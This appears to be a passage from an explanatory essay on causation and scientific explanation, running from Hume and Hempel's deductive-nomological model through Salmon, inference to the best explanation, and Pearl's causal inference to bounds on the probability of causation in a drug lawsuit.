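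Millican finds stronger evidence against the New Hume in what Hume says about free will. Hume argues that human actions are as necessary as the movements of matter, because in both cases we find constant conjunction and infer one event from another. An opponent might object that matter has a further necessity that actions lack. Hume replies that we have no idea of any such necessity. If he had believed in a hidden necessity in matter, he would have granted the premise his opponent needed.

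This seems to settle what Hume thought we can mean by "necessity", but not quite whether he thought there was anything behind the regularities. Kenneth Winkler, who named the New Hume to attack it, suggested that Hume's scepticism may have consisted in refusing to say that there was. Peter Kail objected that this half-concedes Strawson's case, because one cannot leave open the existence of something one cannot think about. Millican reports that most Hume scholars now reject Strawson's reading, though many of them preferred Simon Blackburn's view, on which we project our own expectations onto events, to the regularity theory Millican defends.

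### Two replies

Immanuel Kant rejected step 4. He agreed that we cannot get the concept of a cause by watching events, but argued that we need it before we can experience events at all. As Henderson explains, this would allow us to know something about the world without learning it from experience, even though denying it involves no contradiction. If Kant's argument works, it gives us a reason to think that events have causes. It is less clear that it justifies expecting bread to nourish us, since we could be certain that every event has a cause and still not know whether the next loaf will nourish or poison us.

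The German philosopher Hans Reichenbach accepted Hume's argument but tried to show in 1938 that we should rely on induction anyway. He compared us to a doctor who does not know whether an operation will save a patient, but knows that nothing else could. If something has happened *m* times in *n* trials, Reichenbach's rule is to predict that its frequency will stay close to *m*/*n* as the trials continue. The world may be so disorderly that the frequency never settles down. But if the frequency does approach a limit, the rule must eventually succeed, because by definition *m*/*n* will come as close to that limit as we like and stay there after enough trials.

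Even with this guarantee, we do not know how many trials are enough, and we have to make our predictions now. Many foolish rules have the same guarantee. For example, someone could add to *m*/*n* a number *c* that shrinks towards zero as the trials go on but is large enough to give absurd predictions for the first million. Reichenbach answered that his own rule was simpler and carried the smallest risk. Salmon, in *Hans Reichenbach's vindication of induction*, reports that Reichenbach's arguments have not persuaded most other philosophers, many of whom thought there was no real problem to solve, though Salmon thinks there is one. Still, Reichenbach gives us a reason to go on using induction that does not assume it will work, which is more than Hume thought a philosopher could offer.

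### Whether a regularity explains anything

Hume says much less about explanation than about inference. He thinks human reason can at most trace many particular effects to a few general causes. He lists elasticity, gravity, the cohesion of bodies, and the transfer of motion in collisions. These are probably as far as we will ever get, and whatever lies behind them is "totally shut up from human curiosity and enquiry". When we speak of gravity, we mean certain effects, without understanding the power that produces them.

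Hume was too pessimistic about particular cases. Physicists have since traced elasticity and cohesion to electrical forces between atoms, and biochemists know a great deal about why bread nourishes us, which he thought neither sense nor reason could ever discover. But they made these discoveries in the way he described, by bringing many facts under more general laws. If we ask why electrical charges behave as they do, physicists will answer with further laws.

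One may doubt whether citing a regularity explains anything. Someone who asks why the second billiard ball moved, and is told that balls always move when other balls strike them, may feel they have learned only that the same puzzling thing happens every time. Strawson thinks something about objects must be the reason they behave regularly, and a list of regularities does not identify it.

Hume's example of a stopped watch helps here, although he uses it for a different purpose. A peasant can give no better reason for the stop than that the watch does not usually run right, while a watchmaker finds a grain of dust in the works. Both rely on regularities, since all the watchmaker knows about dust is that it stops wheels like these. Neither has seen a necessary connection. But the watchmaker, unlike the peasant, has told us how this watch differs from those still running and what to remove to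 make it run again.

So a regularity can explain something to a person who did not know about the regularity, even if nobody knows why it holds. Johansson's friend, who had never heard that asbestos causes cancer, learned why he was ill without learning what the fibres do to a lung. If she then asks why asbestos has this effect, she is asking a new question. The answer she got was still useful, even though it left that question open.

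Not every regularity explains what it predicts. Suppose a church clock always strikes just before the town hall clock. Nobody would accept this as the reason why the town hall clock strikes. Even so, Carl Hempel's theory of explanation, the most influential of the twentieth century, relied on laws and valid arguments and did not require the laws to mention causes.

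## Why a sound prediction can fail to explain

If you put a mercury thermometer into hot water, the mercury drops a little before it rises. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, used this as an example of a good scientific explanation. The heat reaches the glass first. The glass expands, which leaves more room inside the tube, so the mercury sinks. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands much more than the glass did and rises.

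Hempel and Oppenheim regarded this explanation as an argument. Some of its premises state particular conditions, such as that the tube is made of glass and that it is in hot water. Others state general laws about how glass and mercury expand. Together they entail that the mercury will drop and then rise. If C₁ to Cₖ are the conditions, L₁ to Lᵣ the laws, and E the sentence describing the explanandum, the argument has the form

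C₁, …, Cₖ, L₁, …, Lᵣ; therefore E.

Hempel later called such explanations deductive-nomological (*nomos* is Greek for "law"). They have to meet four requirements:

- E follows logically from the premises.
- The premises include general laws, and E would not follow without them.
- Experiment or observation could, at least in principle, test the premises.
- The premises are true.

None of these requirements mentions causes. Hempel and Oppenheim still called such explanations causal, because they thought that conditions cause an event if the laws imply that conditions of that kind are always followed by an event of that kind. This is close to Hume's regularity definition, so the striking clocks are likely to be a problem here too.

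Anyone who had known the premises in advance could have deduced that the mercury would drop. Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that explanations and predictions have the same form and differ only in whether we already know the event has happened. They thought an explanation was not fully adequate unless it could have served as a prediction. By this standard, a tyre blowing out at high speed does not fully explain why a car overturned.

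In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), Hempel separated two claims that he and Oppenheim had treated as one. He defended the claim that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction, but thought the converse, that every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation, was open to question.

### Deductions that do not explain

The best-known counterexample to the converse is usually credited to Sylvain Bromberger. A flagpole 10 metres high stands on level ground, and the sun is 30 degrees above the horizon. Since light travels in straight lines, the shadow is 10 / tan 30° ≈ 17.3 metres long. This explains the length of the shadow. But someone who has measured the shadow can use the same law to work out the height of the flagpole, which is 17.3 × tan 30° ≈ 10 metres. This argument also meets all four requirements and is a good way to find out how high the flagpole is.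 But it does not explain why the flagpole is that high. We would have to ask whoever put it up. The same difficulty about direction arose with Aristotle's planets.

Hempel discusses a similar case. A pendulum of length *l* takes a time *T* = 2π√(*l*/*g*) for a full swing, where *g* is the acceleration of free fall, so a pendulum 100 centimetres long takes about two seconds. We can calculate the time from the length or the length from the time, but Hempel admits that only the first calculation sounds like an explanation. Perhaps this is because we can change the time by changing the length, but can't change the length by changing the time. Hempel finds this questionable, since we can also change the time at will, by changing the length.

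This reply seems to grant the point it was supposed to answer, because we still have to change the length to change the period. We can also change the period without changing the length by taking the pendulum to the Moon, where gravity is weaker, though Hempel assumes that it stays in one place. He was even willing to let later events explain earlier ones. A ray of light takes the quickest path between two points, and he thought that its arrival at the second point could help explain why it had passed through a certain place on the way. People object that a later event cannot bring about an earlier one, but Hempel did not think anyone had given "bringing about" a precise meaning.

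Suppose that a storm always follows a sharp fall in a barometer's reading. We could then deduce from the reading that a storm is coming, but the reading would not explain the storm, because falling air pressure causes both. Hempel considers a medical case with the same structure. Koplik spots, which are small whitish spots inside the cheeks, appear before the other symptoms of measles. If the other symptoms always follow, a doctor can deduce from the spots that a patient will have a fever. Hempel agrees that we would not say the patient had a fever because he had had the spots. He suggests that we hesitate because we doubt that a strict law links the spots to the later symptoms. Injecting a little of the virus into the cheek, for example, might produce the spots without the disease.

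One could say something similar about the barometer, since pumping air out of a chamber lowers the reading of a barometer inside it and no storm follows. But this makes explanation depend on whether the regularity has exceptions. If nobody could ever produce the spots without the disease, Hempel would have to accept that the spots explain the fever. That seems wrong, because the virus would still cause both.

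A deduction can also rely on something irrelevant, as in this example from the American philosopher Wesley Salmon. John Jones regularly takes his wife's birth-control pills. No man who regularly takes birth-control pills becomes pregnant. Therefore John Jones does not become pregnant.

The generalisation about men and pills passes a test for laws that Hempel borrows from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, which counts against any defender of Hempel who denies that it is a law. Even if all the members of a certain school board are bald, this is not a law, because it gives us no reason to think that someone else would be bald if he were a member. The generalisation about pills does tell us what would happen to other men who took them. As worded, the argument also meets Hempel and Oppenheim's requirement that the conclusion should not follow without the laws. It still fails to explain, because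 the pills made no difference to John Jones.

### Explaining what nobody could have predicted

The philosopher Michael Scriven attacked the claim that Hempel did defend. Only people with syphilis get paresis, a brain disease, and only a small percentage of them develop it. A doctor who knows only that a patient has syphilis should therefore predict that he will not develop paresis. But if he does, Scriven argued, his syphilis explains why.

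Hempel replied that only people with a ticket can win the Irish Sweepstakes, but that buying one does not explain why a man won. Most people will probably agree with Hempel about the lottery and with Scriven about paresis. One difference is that the infection damages the brain, whereas buying a ticket does not make that ticket come up.

Hempel also had a more careful answer, which he illustrated with skin cancer. Strong ultraviolet radiation gives some people skin cancer but not others. Suppose some people are "radiation-sensitive" and always get cancer after strong exposure. When someone gets cancer after such exposure, we have reason to think she was sensitive. Her sensitivity and the exposure together entail that she would get cancer, and a doctor who could have tested her sensitivity beforehand could have predicted it. Hempel called an explanation "self-evidencing" if the event it explains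 is an indispensable part of the evidence for it. He argued that such explanations are not circular, because a person who asks why something happened already accepts that it did.

This works well against another of Scriven's examples, in which a bridge collapses from metal fatigue and the collapse is our only evidence that the fatigue was severe enough to cause it. If engineers had known how severe the fatigue was, they could have predicted the collapse. It works less well for cancer and paresis, because Hempel has to assume that a hidden condition guarantees the disease. Until someone finds that condition, calling a patient "radiation-sensitive" is about as informative as saying that opium puts people to sleep because it has a soporific virtue. And if chance partly determines which cells the radiation damages, there may be no such condition.

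Scriven also argued that people can explain things without knowing any laws. If you knock a table with your knee and a bottle of ink spills onto the carpet, you know why there is a stain, and so would a cave-man. Hempel answered that the cave-man must be relying on some general assumption. If he assumes that any opaque liquid stains any cloth, he will wrongly expect mercury to leave a stain. The mercury example shows that this assumption is false, but not that he is wrong about what caused the ink stain.

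Hempel accepted explanations that rely on statistical laws. For example, penicillin may explain why someone recovered from a streptococcus infection, although not everyone who takes it recovers. James Woodward summarises Hempel's view as holding that such an explanation is good to the extent that it makes the event highly probable. This standard still excludes paresis. But Salmon (1978), in *Why Ask, "Why?"?*, reports that Hempel withdrew the requirement of high probability in a postscript dated 1976. This was a large concession, because Hempel had held that any acceptable answer to "why did it happen?" must show that the event was to be expected.

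### From relevance to causal processes

In Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, that principle was the target. Salmon proposed that we explain an event by citing whatever makes a difference to its probability, even if the probability remains low. Among things of kind A, a factor C is statistically relevant to B if

P(B | A and C) ≠ P(B | A),

that is, if B is more or less probable among the As with C than among As in general.

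This handles most of the counterexamples. A man has no chance of becoming pregnant whether or not he takes the pills, so they are irrelevant. Syphilis is relevant to paresis, because it raises the probability from zero to a few per cent. The barometer reading is relevant to the storm at first, but once we know the air pressure, the reading tells us nothing more:

P(storm | low pressure and low reading) = P(storm | low pressure).

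Salmon would say that the pressure "screens off" the reading from the storm.

The flagpole is still a problem, because relevance is symmetric. P(B | A) / P(B) always equals P(A | B) / P(A), since both equal P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B)). If a tall flagpole makes a long shadow twice as probable, a long shadow also makes a tall flagpole twice as probable.

By 1978 Salmon no longer thought a collection of relevant factors was "much of anything in the way of an explanation". Sailors had known for centuries that the tides follow the moon, and they rightly believed they did not understand why. Salmon thought statistical regularities themselves need a causal explanation.

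His main example was a group of 2,235 American soldiers who watched a nuclear test in 1957, eight of whom developed leukaemia. That rate was below one in a hundred but higher than normal. A soldier's distance from the explosion is statistically relevant to his illness. To explain why, we have to add that radiation travelled from the bomb to the soldier and changed his cells in a way that made leukaemia more likely.

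Salmon used the term "causal process" for something that carries an influence from one place to another. He distinguished such processes from mere appearances by asking whether they can transmit a mark, a test that came from Hans Reichenbach. If a car scrapes against a wall, it transmits a mark, because the scratch stays on the car as it drives on. If the car's shadow passes over the wall, the wall distorts the shadow, but the shadow cannot transmit the distortion and regains its shape as soon as it is past. Salmon thought this answered Hume's question about what connects a cause with its effect without requiring a mysterious power, because to transmit a mark is just to have it at every point along the way.

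Deducing the flagpole's height from its shadow does not explain the height, because light travels past the flagpole to the ground and nothing travels back from the shadow to make the flagpole 10 metres high. But tracing causal processes does not solve every problem. The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock pointed out in 1995 that a cue may leave blue chalk on a billiard ball. The ball carries the chalk into the pocket along with its momentum, but the chalk does not explain why the ball went in. It is also hard to see what process could connect a plant's death with the fact that nobody watered it.

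We can also keep the deduction and add the causes to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* describes how Michael Strevens does this by requiring the steps of the deduction to mirror the causal influences, so that we may deduce the effect from the cause but not the reverse. He also removes any premise that the conclusion does not need, or replaces it with a weaker one. This would presumably remove the pills from the explanation of why John Jones is not pregnant, since we can explain that without them. An explanation can then still be an argument, as Hempel thought, but we need to know about causes before we can say which arguments explain.

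### Inference to the best explanation

Dark lines in a star's light show that something has absorbed certain wavelengths. Astronomers explain the lines by saying that the star's atmosphere contains, for instance, hydrogen, and Hempel notes that the lines may be the only evidence of the hydrogen. In that case, astronomers believe the hydrogen is there because it would explain the lines.

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce called this kind of reasoning abduction. We notice something surprising, see that it would be expected if a certain hypothesis were true, and conclude that there is reason to suspect the hypothesis is true. In 1965 Gilbert Harman described a bolder form, which he called inference to the best explanation. In it, we conclude that a hypothesis is true because it would explain the evidence better than any rival.

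We can read Salmon's argument for the existence of atoms in this way. Physicists can calculate the number of molecules in a mole, a standard amount of a substance, from the jittering of smoke particles in a gas. They can get the same number by passing an electric current through a solution of a silver salt. Depositing a mole of silver takes 96,487 coulombs of charge, and dividing this by the charge on one electron, 1.602 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, gives about 6.02 × 10²³. If there were no atoms, Salmon says, this agreement would be as miraculous as if California harvested exactly as many grapes each year as Brazil produced coffee beans.

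Peter Lipton distinguished two senses in which an explanation can be the best. It can be the likeliest, meaning the one most probably true, or the loveliest, meaning the one that would give us the most understanding if it were true. That opium makes people sleepy because of its soporific virtue is very likely but not at all lovely. A conspiracy theory may be lovely because it would make sense of many odd facts at once, even if it is very unlikely. If "best" only means "likeliest", Harman's rule is just to believe what is probably true, which doesn't help us find out what that is. Lipton therefore thought that we use loveliness as a guide to likeliness.

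Bas van Fraassen argued in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989) that we can only compare the explanations somebody has thought of, and that the best of these may be the best of a bad lot. Suppose investigators think that only excessive load, outside damage or metal fatigue could have made a bridge collapse. They rule out the first two and infer fatigue. If the wind in fact made the bridge sway until it broke, they will get the wrong answer however carefully they compare their three explanations.

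Some philosophers reply that we should accept the best explanation only if it is good enough. This would stop us from accepting weak explanations, but a false explanation can seem very good. Many eighteenth-century chemists, for example, were satisfied that things burn by giving off a substance called phlogiston.

Lipton's cleverer reply starts from van Fraassen's concession that scientists may be good at ranking the explanations they have. They rank them using background theories, and the rankings would be unreliable if those theories were mostly false. Scientists arrived at those theories by earlier inferences of the same kind, so the sets of explanations they chose from then cannot all have lacked a true one. This is a good answer to someone who grants that scientists rank explanations reliably, but a more thorough sceptic would not grant that.

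The objection is probably more serious in some subjects than in others. A mechanic has good reason to think she knows nearly all the ways a car can fail to start, but it is much less clear that physicists have thought of nearly all the possible theories of matter.

### The sick aliens of planet Zorg

Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, tested whether people use the quality of an explanation as a guide to its truth. She measured simplicity by the number of causes an explanation cites. Her participants, all university students, read about an alien called Treda who had sore "minttels" and purple spots. One disease always caused both symptoms, a second caused only the sore minttels, and a third caused only the spots. Nothing else was known to cause either symptom, so van Fraassen's worry did not arise. The participants had to choose the most satisfying explanation.

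In the first experiment, some of the 48 participants learned nothing about how common the diseases were, and 96% of these chose the single disease. Others had to choose between two diseases that each caused both symptoms, and 92% of them chose the more common one.

The second experiment set simplicity against probability. Each of 144 participants learned how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease. In the most extreme version, 50 had the disease that caused both symptoms, while 610 had one of the other two diseases and 620 had the other. If those two diseases occur independently, about 504 aliens should have both, which makes the pair ten times as probable as the single disease. Even so, 39% of participants chose the single disease. As a group, the participants chose as if they had started by thinking the simpler explanation about four times as likely as the more complex one and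 then correctly adjusted for the numbers. Each person made only one choice, so we cannot tell whether anyone reasoned this way. Of the participants, 69% could solve a problem that required the same kind of calculation.

In the third experiment, 108 participants saw pictures of aliens with and without each disease instead of reading the totals. After choosing an explanation, they estimated how common the diseases were. The single disease that caused both symptoms affected about 7% of the aliens. When the pair of diseases was twice as probable as the single disease, people who had chosen the single disease estimated its frequency at 19% on average, and the others at 8%. When the pair was ten times as probable, the averages were 29% and 10%, though this difference was not statistically significant by itself.

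Lombrozo thinks people overestimated how common the disease was because they had chosen it as the explanation. They might instead have chosen it because they remembered it as more common than it was. She replies that such errors would then have appeared in every version of the task, but they appeared only when the simpler explanation was improbable. Her reply is suggestive but not conclusive, because the other two diseases were much more common in those versions, and this may have confused some people about the rare one.

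The last experiment, with 48 participants, used a version in which the pair was one and a half times as probable as the single disease. Some participants also learned that about 73 aliens had both diseases of the pair, so they did not have to calculate anything. Only 17% of them chose the single disease, compared with 61% in the same version of the second experiment. Others did not get this figure but had to choose the "most likely" explanation instead of the "most satisfying" one, and 46% of them chose the single disease. People seem to rely on simplicity mainly when they find the probabilities hard to work out. Explaining and inferring therefore affect each other. Clearer information about probability changed which explanation people found satisfying, and the explanation they had chosen may have changed their estimates of how common a disease was.

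Later studies complicated the idea that people prefer fewer causes. In *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* (2017), Pacer and Lombrozo found that the preference depends on how many causes an explanation leaves unexplained. Lombrozo and Vasilyeva give the example of a doctor who explains a patient's symptoms by pneumonia and a sarcoma, a kind of tumour, and a second doctor who adds that HIV contributed to both. The second doctor cites three causes instead of two but leaves only one unexplained, and people tend to prefer explanations like hers. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, a study of 544 adults, found that the preference for simpler explanations was strongest when the patient had two independent effects to explain, and that people favoured the more complex explanation under one of the causal structures.

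Some of these preferences make inference worse. Lombrozo and Vasilyeva describe experiments by Khemlani, Sussman and Oppenheimer in which two equally common diseases could explain a patient's symptom, but one would also have produced a second effect that nobody had tested for. Participants preferred the disease without the second effect and judged it more likely. Without a test, though, participants had no evidence that the effect was absent, and so no reason to think either disease more likely.

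## How causal effects are inferred, and what they leave open about a single case

A falling barometer is a good sign that a storm is coming, but pushing the needle down won't cause one. Statisticians write the probability of a storm when the reading is low as P(storm | low reading). They write the probability of a storm when someone has forced the reading down as P(storm | do(low reading)), using a notation that the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced. Forcing the reading down is an intervention, which means setting a variable from outside. Most data come from situations in which nobody intervened, and we want to use them to learn what would happen if somebody did.

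Pearl sorts questions into three levels, which he calls the ladder of causation. The lowest is seeing, or finding out what goes with what. Above it is doing, which concerns the results of interventions. At the top is imagining, which concerns what would have happened if something had been different. The four questions that Dawid and Musio ask about Juanita, the woman in their discussion of the Lipitor lawsuit, cover all three levels:

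- Forecasting: Juanita has started taking Lipitor. Is she likely to develop diabetes?
- Backcasting: Juanita has developed diabetes. Did she take Lipitor?
- Decision: Juanita is considering whether to take Lipitor. What should she do?
- Attribution: Juanita took Lipitor and developed diabetes. Was that because of the drug?

Forecasting and backcasting only require seeing, which here means knowing how often the drug and the disease occur together in women like Juanita. Statisticians usually do backcasting with Bayes's theorem, and many have said that it gives the "probabilities of causes". Dawid and Musio object to this phrase, because we could be certain that Juanita took Lipitor and still not know whether it caused her diabetes. Her decision whether to take the drug is a question about doing. Attribution requires imagining, because it depends on whether she would have become diabetic without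 the drug.

### Structural equations

Suppose a hospital has a drug for some disease. Half of its patients are severely ill and half have a mild form. Doctors give the drug to 80% of the severe patients and 20% of the mild ones. The recovery rates are as follows:

| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 90% | 80% |
| Severe | 50% | 40% |

A structural-equation model has one equation for each variable, which says how the other variables fix its value. If S is severity, X is treatment and Y is recovery, the hospital's model is

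S = U₁
X = f(S, U₂)
Y = g(X, S, U₃).

The U's stand for everything the model leaves out, such as a doctor's reasons for treating one severe patient and not another. Their values come from outside the model and make up the context. If we knew a patient's context, we could work out from the equations whether he got the drug and whether he recovered. We have to use probabilities because we do not know the context.

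To represent the intervention do(X = 1), we replace the equation for X with X = 1 and leave the other equations alone. This gives structural equations a direction that ordinary formulas lack. We can solve the pendulum formula for either the length or the period, but as a structural equation it only determines the period from the length. If we replace that equation to set the period ourselves, the length doesn't change.

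A causal graph shows which variables appear in which equations. Here, arrows run from S to X, from S to Y and from X to Y. An intervention on X removes the arrow from S to X, because severity no longer influences who gets the drug.

### Why the drug looks harmful

Doctors give a drug to 500 of 1,000 patients. Among those treated, 200 of 400 severe cases and 90 of 100 mild cases recover, or 58% overall. Among those untreated, 40 of 100 severe cases and 320 of 400 mild cases recover, or 72% overall. The drug seems to do harm, but treated patients recover more often than untreated ones among both severe cases (50% versus 40%) and mild cases (90% versus 80%). Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. Severity is a confounder here because it makes treatment more likely and recovery less likely.

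If the hospital treated everybody, half of the treated patients would be mild, and the recovery rate would be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70. If it treated nobody, the rate would be 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.60. On average, then, the drug raises the chance of recovery by ten percentage points. The general rule is the adjustment formula,

P(Y = 1 | do(X = x)) = Σₛ P(Y = 1 | X = x, S = s) × P(S = s).

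Adjustment takes a treatment's recovery rate at each degree of severity and weights it by how common that degree is among all patients. The plain comparison goes wrong because it weights the rates by how common each degree is among the patients who got that treatment.

The formula works only if there are treated and untreated patients at every degree of severity, since otherwise we would have no rate to put in. Patients of a given severity must also recover at the same rate whether their doctors chose the treatment or someone imposed it. This would fail if, for example, doctors preferred to treat younger patients and age affected recovery. Dawid and Musio say that we have to know, or reasonably assume, how the doctor chose, and have data on whatever the choice depended on. They add that we generally cannot test such assumptions in practice.

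Finally, the treatment must not affect the variable we adjust for. Suppose the hospital's table divides patients by whether their blood pressure was high a week after treatment started, instead of by severity. With the same numbers, 80% of treated patients and 20% of untreated ones have high blood pressure. If there is no confounder, the drug is raising blood pressure and so making patients less likely to recover. The plain comparison of 58% with 72% is then correct, and the drug is harmful. *Causality and Statistical Learning* (Gelman, 2010) reports that even R. A. Fisher, a founder of modern statistics, once made the mistake of adjusting for something the treatment had affected.

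We cannot determine from the numbers in the table whether to adjust. Pearl made this point in a 2019 post on the blog Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice, replying to Gelman, who had asked him to recognise that regression and similar statistical methods solve real problems in causal inference. Pearl refused, arguing that every solution to a causal problem rests on causal assumptions, which these methods cannot represent. The two readings of the hospital's table support him, though with many kinds of patients we would need regression to estimate the recovery rates.

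Some computer programs try to find the causal graph from data alone. They look for variables that become independent once we hold others fixed, as a barometer reading and a storm do once we know the air pressure. Gelman considers this hopeless in most of social science, because anything that could plausibly have an effect has an effect that is not exactly zero. In the hospital's data, for example, all three variables remain related whatever we hold fixed, so a program could not choose between the story about severity and the story about blood pressure. Gelman accepts some exceptions, such as in genetics, where genes on different chromosomes may really have independent effects.

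A randomised trial avoids most of these problems. If a coin toss determines which patients get the drug, neither the severity of their illness nor anything else about them can influence the choice, so simply comparing the treated and untreated groups gives the right answer.

Sometimes we can't randomise the treatment itself, but we can randomise something that affects it. In one of Dawid and Musio's examples, some students, chosen at random, are encouraged to study. We can't measure the effect of studying by comparing students who study a lot with those who study little, because able students may both study more and score higher. But suppose encouragement adds, on average, two hours of study and six points on the test. If it affects scores only through study, and an extra hour raises every student's score by the same amount, then each hour adds three points. Economists call the encouragement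 an instrumental variable. Both assumptions are strong, since encouragement might also make students more confident in the test, and an hour of study is unlikely to help everyone equally.

### One patient who recovered

Suppose the hospital now runs a randomised trial without recording severity. As expected, 70% of treated patients and 60% of untreated patients recover. The trial is so large that we can ignore sampling error. Karl, one of the treated patients, recovers. We want to know whether he recovered because of the drug, meaning that he would have stayed ill without it. Lawyers call this the "but for" test.

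The probability that he passes it, given that he took the drug and recovered, is the probability of causation. Pearl calls it the probability of necessity. To calculate it, we divide patients into four types: those the drug helps, who recover only with it; those it harms, who recover only without it; those who recover either way; and those who recover neither way. Let *h* be the proportion it helps and *d* the proportion it harms. Treated patients recover if the drug helps them or if they recover either way, so these two types make up 70%. Untreated patients recover if the drug would harm them or if they recover either way, and these make up 60%. Subtracting gives

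*h* − *d* = 0.10.

Since *d* cannot be negative, *h* is at least 0.10. It is at most 0.40, because everyone the drug helps would stay ill without it, and only 40% of patients would. Karl belongs to the 70% who recover with the drug, so the probability that it helped him is *h*/0.70, which lies between 1/7 and 4/7. Both extremes are possible:

| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Drug helps | 10% | 40% |
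| Drug harms | 0% | 30% |
| Recover either way | 60% | 30% |
| Recover neither way | 30% | 0% |

In both populations, 70% recover with the drug and 60% without it. We could not learn from a larger trial which population we are studying, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug. So we can know the average effect exactly and still not know whether the drug probably cured Karl.

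Structural equations do not remove the difficulty. Suppose each patient has a number U, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and treated patients recover if U is below 0.7. If untreated patients recover when U is below 0.6, we have population A. If they recover when U is above 0.4, we have population B, in which the drug helps everyone with U below 0.4 and harms everyone with U above 0.7. Given either model, we can use Pearl's method to answer the question about Karl in three steps. We infer from his recovery that his U is below 0.7, set X = 0 while keeping U as it is, and compute the probability that he stays ill. That probability is 1/7 in model A and 4/7 in model B, although both models predict the same results for every possible trial.

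For any randomised trial, the lower bound depends on the relative risk RR, which is the rate of the outcome among the treated divided by the rate among the untreated:

1 − 1/RR ≤ PC ≤ P(Y = 0 | do(X = 0)) / P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)).

Here PC is the probability of causation. We replace a negative lower bound with 0 and an upper bound above 1 with 1. In Karl's trial RR is 7/6, which gives 1/7 again.

If the relative risk is above 2, the probability of causation must be above one half, which is the standard of proof in many civil cases. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* gives an example in which 30% of headaches go away within half an hour with aspirin and 12% without it. If a woman takes aspirin and her headache goes away, the probability that the aspirin was responsible is at least 1 − 12/30, or 60%. But a relative risk below 2 does not show that the probability is below one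 half. In Karl's case the relative risk is only about 1.17, yet the probability that the drug cured him may still be 57%. If the outcome were an injury, a court could say that he had not proved his case, but not that the drug probably hadn't harmed him.

### Narrowing the bounds

More information about the patients can narrow the bounds. Suppose the trial did record severity. Among mild patients, the drug helps at least 10% and at most 20%, since only 20% stay ill without it. Among severe patients, it helps at least 10% and at most 50%, since only 50% recover with it. In the whole trial it therefore helps between 10% and 35%. This rules out population B and lowers the upper bound for Karl from 4/7 to 1/2, even if we do not know how ill he was.

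If we know that a patient's case is mild, the probability of causation is between 1/9 and 2/9. If we know that it is severe, the probability is between 1/5 and 1, a much wider range than we had before we learned anything about him. Knowing the severity narrows the range on average across all patients, but it can widen the range for one patient.

Knowing about the steps between a cause and its effect also helps, but sometimes only a little. Dawid, Humphreys and Musio (2019), in *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators*, imagine a medicine that raises the proportion of healthy schoolchildren from one third to two thirds. Ann took it and is healthy, so the probability that it made her healthy is between 0.5 and 1. If the steps from the medicine to her health are all alike, even an unlimited number of favourable observations of them might raise the lower bound only to 0.58. We can learn more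 from a single observation when the steps differ. Suppose children can get the medicine only by prescription, and that it cures everyone who would otherwise be ill. If Ann took what her doctor prescribed, the probability that the prescription made her healthy is exactly 2/3, and the remaining 1/3 is the probability that she would have been healthy anyway.

Combining a trial with data about people who chose their own treatment can also be informative. Jin Tian and Pearl illustrated this in 2000 with invented figures. Of 2,000 people, half choose to take a certain drug. Two of them die, compared with 28 of those who do not take it. In a trial, 16 in 1,000 die with the drug and 14 in 1,000 without it. Based on the trial's death rate without the drug, 28 of the 2,000 would have died if nobody had taken it. The 28 deaths among people who did not take the drug already account for that total, so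 both people who took it and died would have lived without it. From the trial alone, we could say only that the probability of causation was at least 12.5%.

Pearl (2015), in *Causes of Effects and Effects of Causes*, argues that bounds from such combined data can sometimes meet legal standards of causation. The reasoning is correct, but in this example it requires very exact figures. If 15 rather than 14 in 1,000 had died without the drug in the trial, the data would no longer show that the drug caused either death.

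We can also narrow the bounds by making assumptions. If we assume that the drug harms nobody, which statisticians call monotonicity, the probability for Karl is exactly 1/7. A weaker assumption is that patients who would do well with the drug also tend to do well without it. This would lower the upper bound for Karl from 4/7 to 2/5. *Probabilities of Causation for Continuous Outcomes* (2026) uses assumptions of this kind for outcomes that are a matter of degree.

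Xie and Li (2026), in *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams*, bound the probability of causation when researchers know only part of the causal graph. Their method finds the smallest and largest values among all populations consistent with what the researchers know. The data on different confounders may come from separate studies. Shu, Lei and Li (2026), in *General Probabilities of Causation with Causal Knowledge*, narrow the bounds for treatments and outcomes with more than two possible values, such as several doses of a drug. Both groups tested their bounds on simulated data.

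All these calculations assume that something about Karl already settled whether he would recover without the drug. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, consider outcomes that depend partly on chance. If, apart from the drug, only severity and chance affected recovery, then once we knew how ill Karl was, his recovery with the drug would tell us nothing more about what would have happened without it. The probability that he would have stayed ill without the drug would be 20% if he was mildly ill and 60% if severely ill.

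Hidden confounders again leave us with only bounds, but assumptions about chance can narrow them. Watson and Beckers used data on 48,842 people to fit a model of how a bachelor's degree affects income, then hid everyone's age, which affects both. Without further assumptions, the range for the probability of necessity was 0.34 wide. It shrank to 0.07 when they assumed that every hidden factor left at least a certain amount to chance. They could choose the right amount only because they had built the model, and they call it optimistic for real data.

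### The Lipitor case on appeal

The women who sued Pfizer lacked the figures for such calculations. According to Justia's *Plaintiffs Appealing Case Management Order 100 v. Pfizer, Inc* (2018), a summary of their appeal, the trial court had asked whether any of them had evidence that would let her claim proceed. Some could show only that they had not been diabetic before taking Lipitor, were diagnosed afterwards, and lacked certain risk factors. The court rejected this evidence, and the appeal court upheld its judgment for Pfizer. The absence of other risk factors does matter, because it made a woman less likely to become diabetic without the drug. But many people with few risk factors develop diabetes, and we would need to know how many of them do so with and without Lipitor.

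Even with perfect data, somebody has to decide what to compare Juanita's case with. Dawid and Musio point out that she might have taken 40 milligrams instead of 80, or stopped after two years instead of three, and each alternative may give a different answer.

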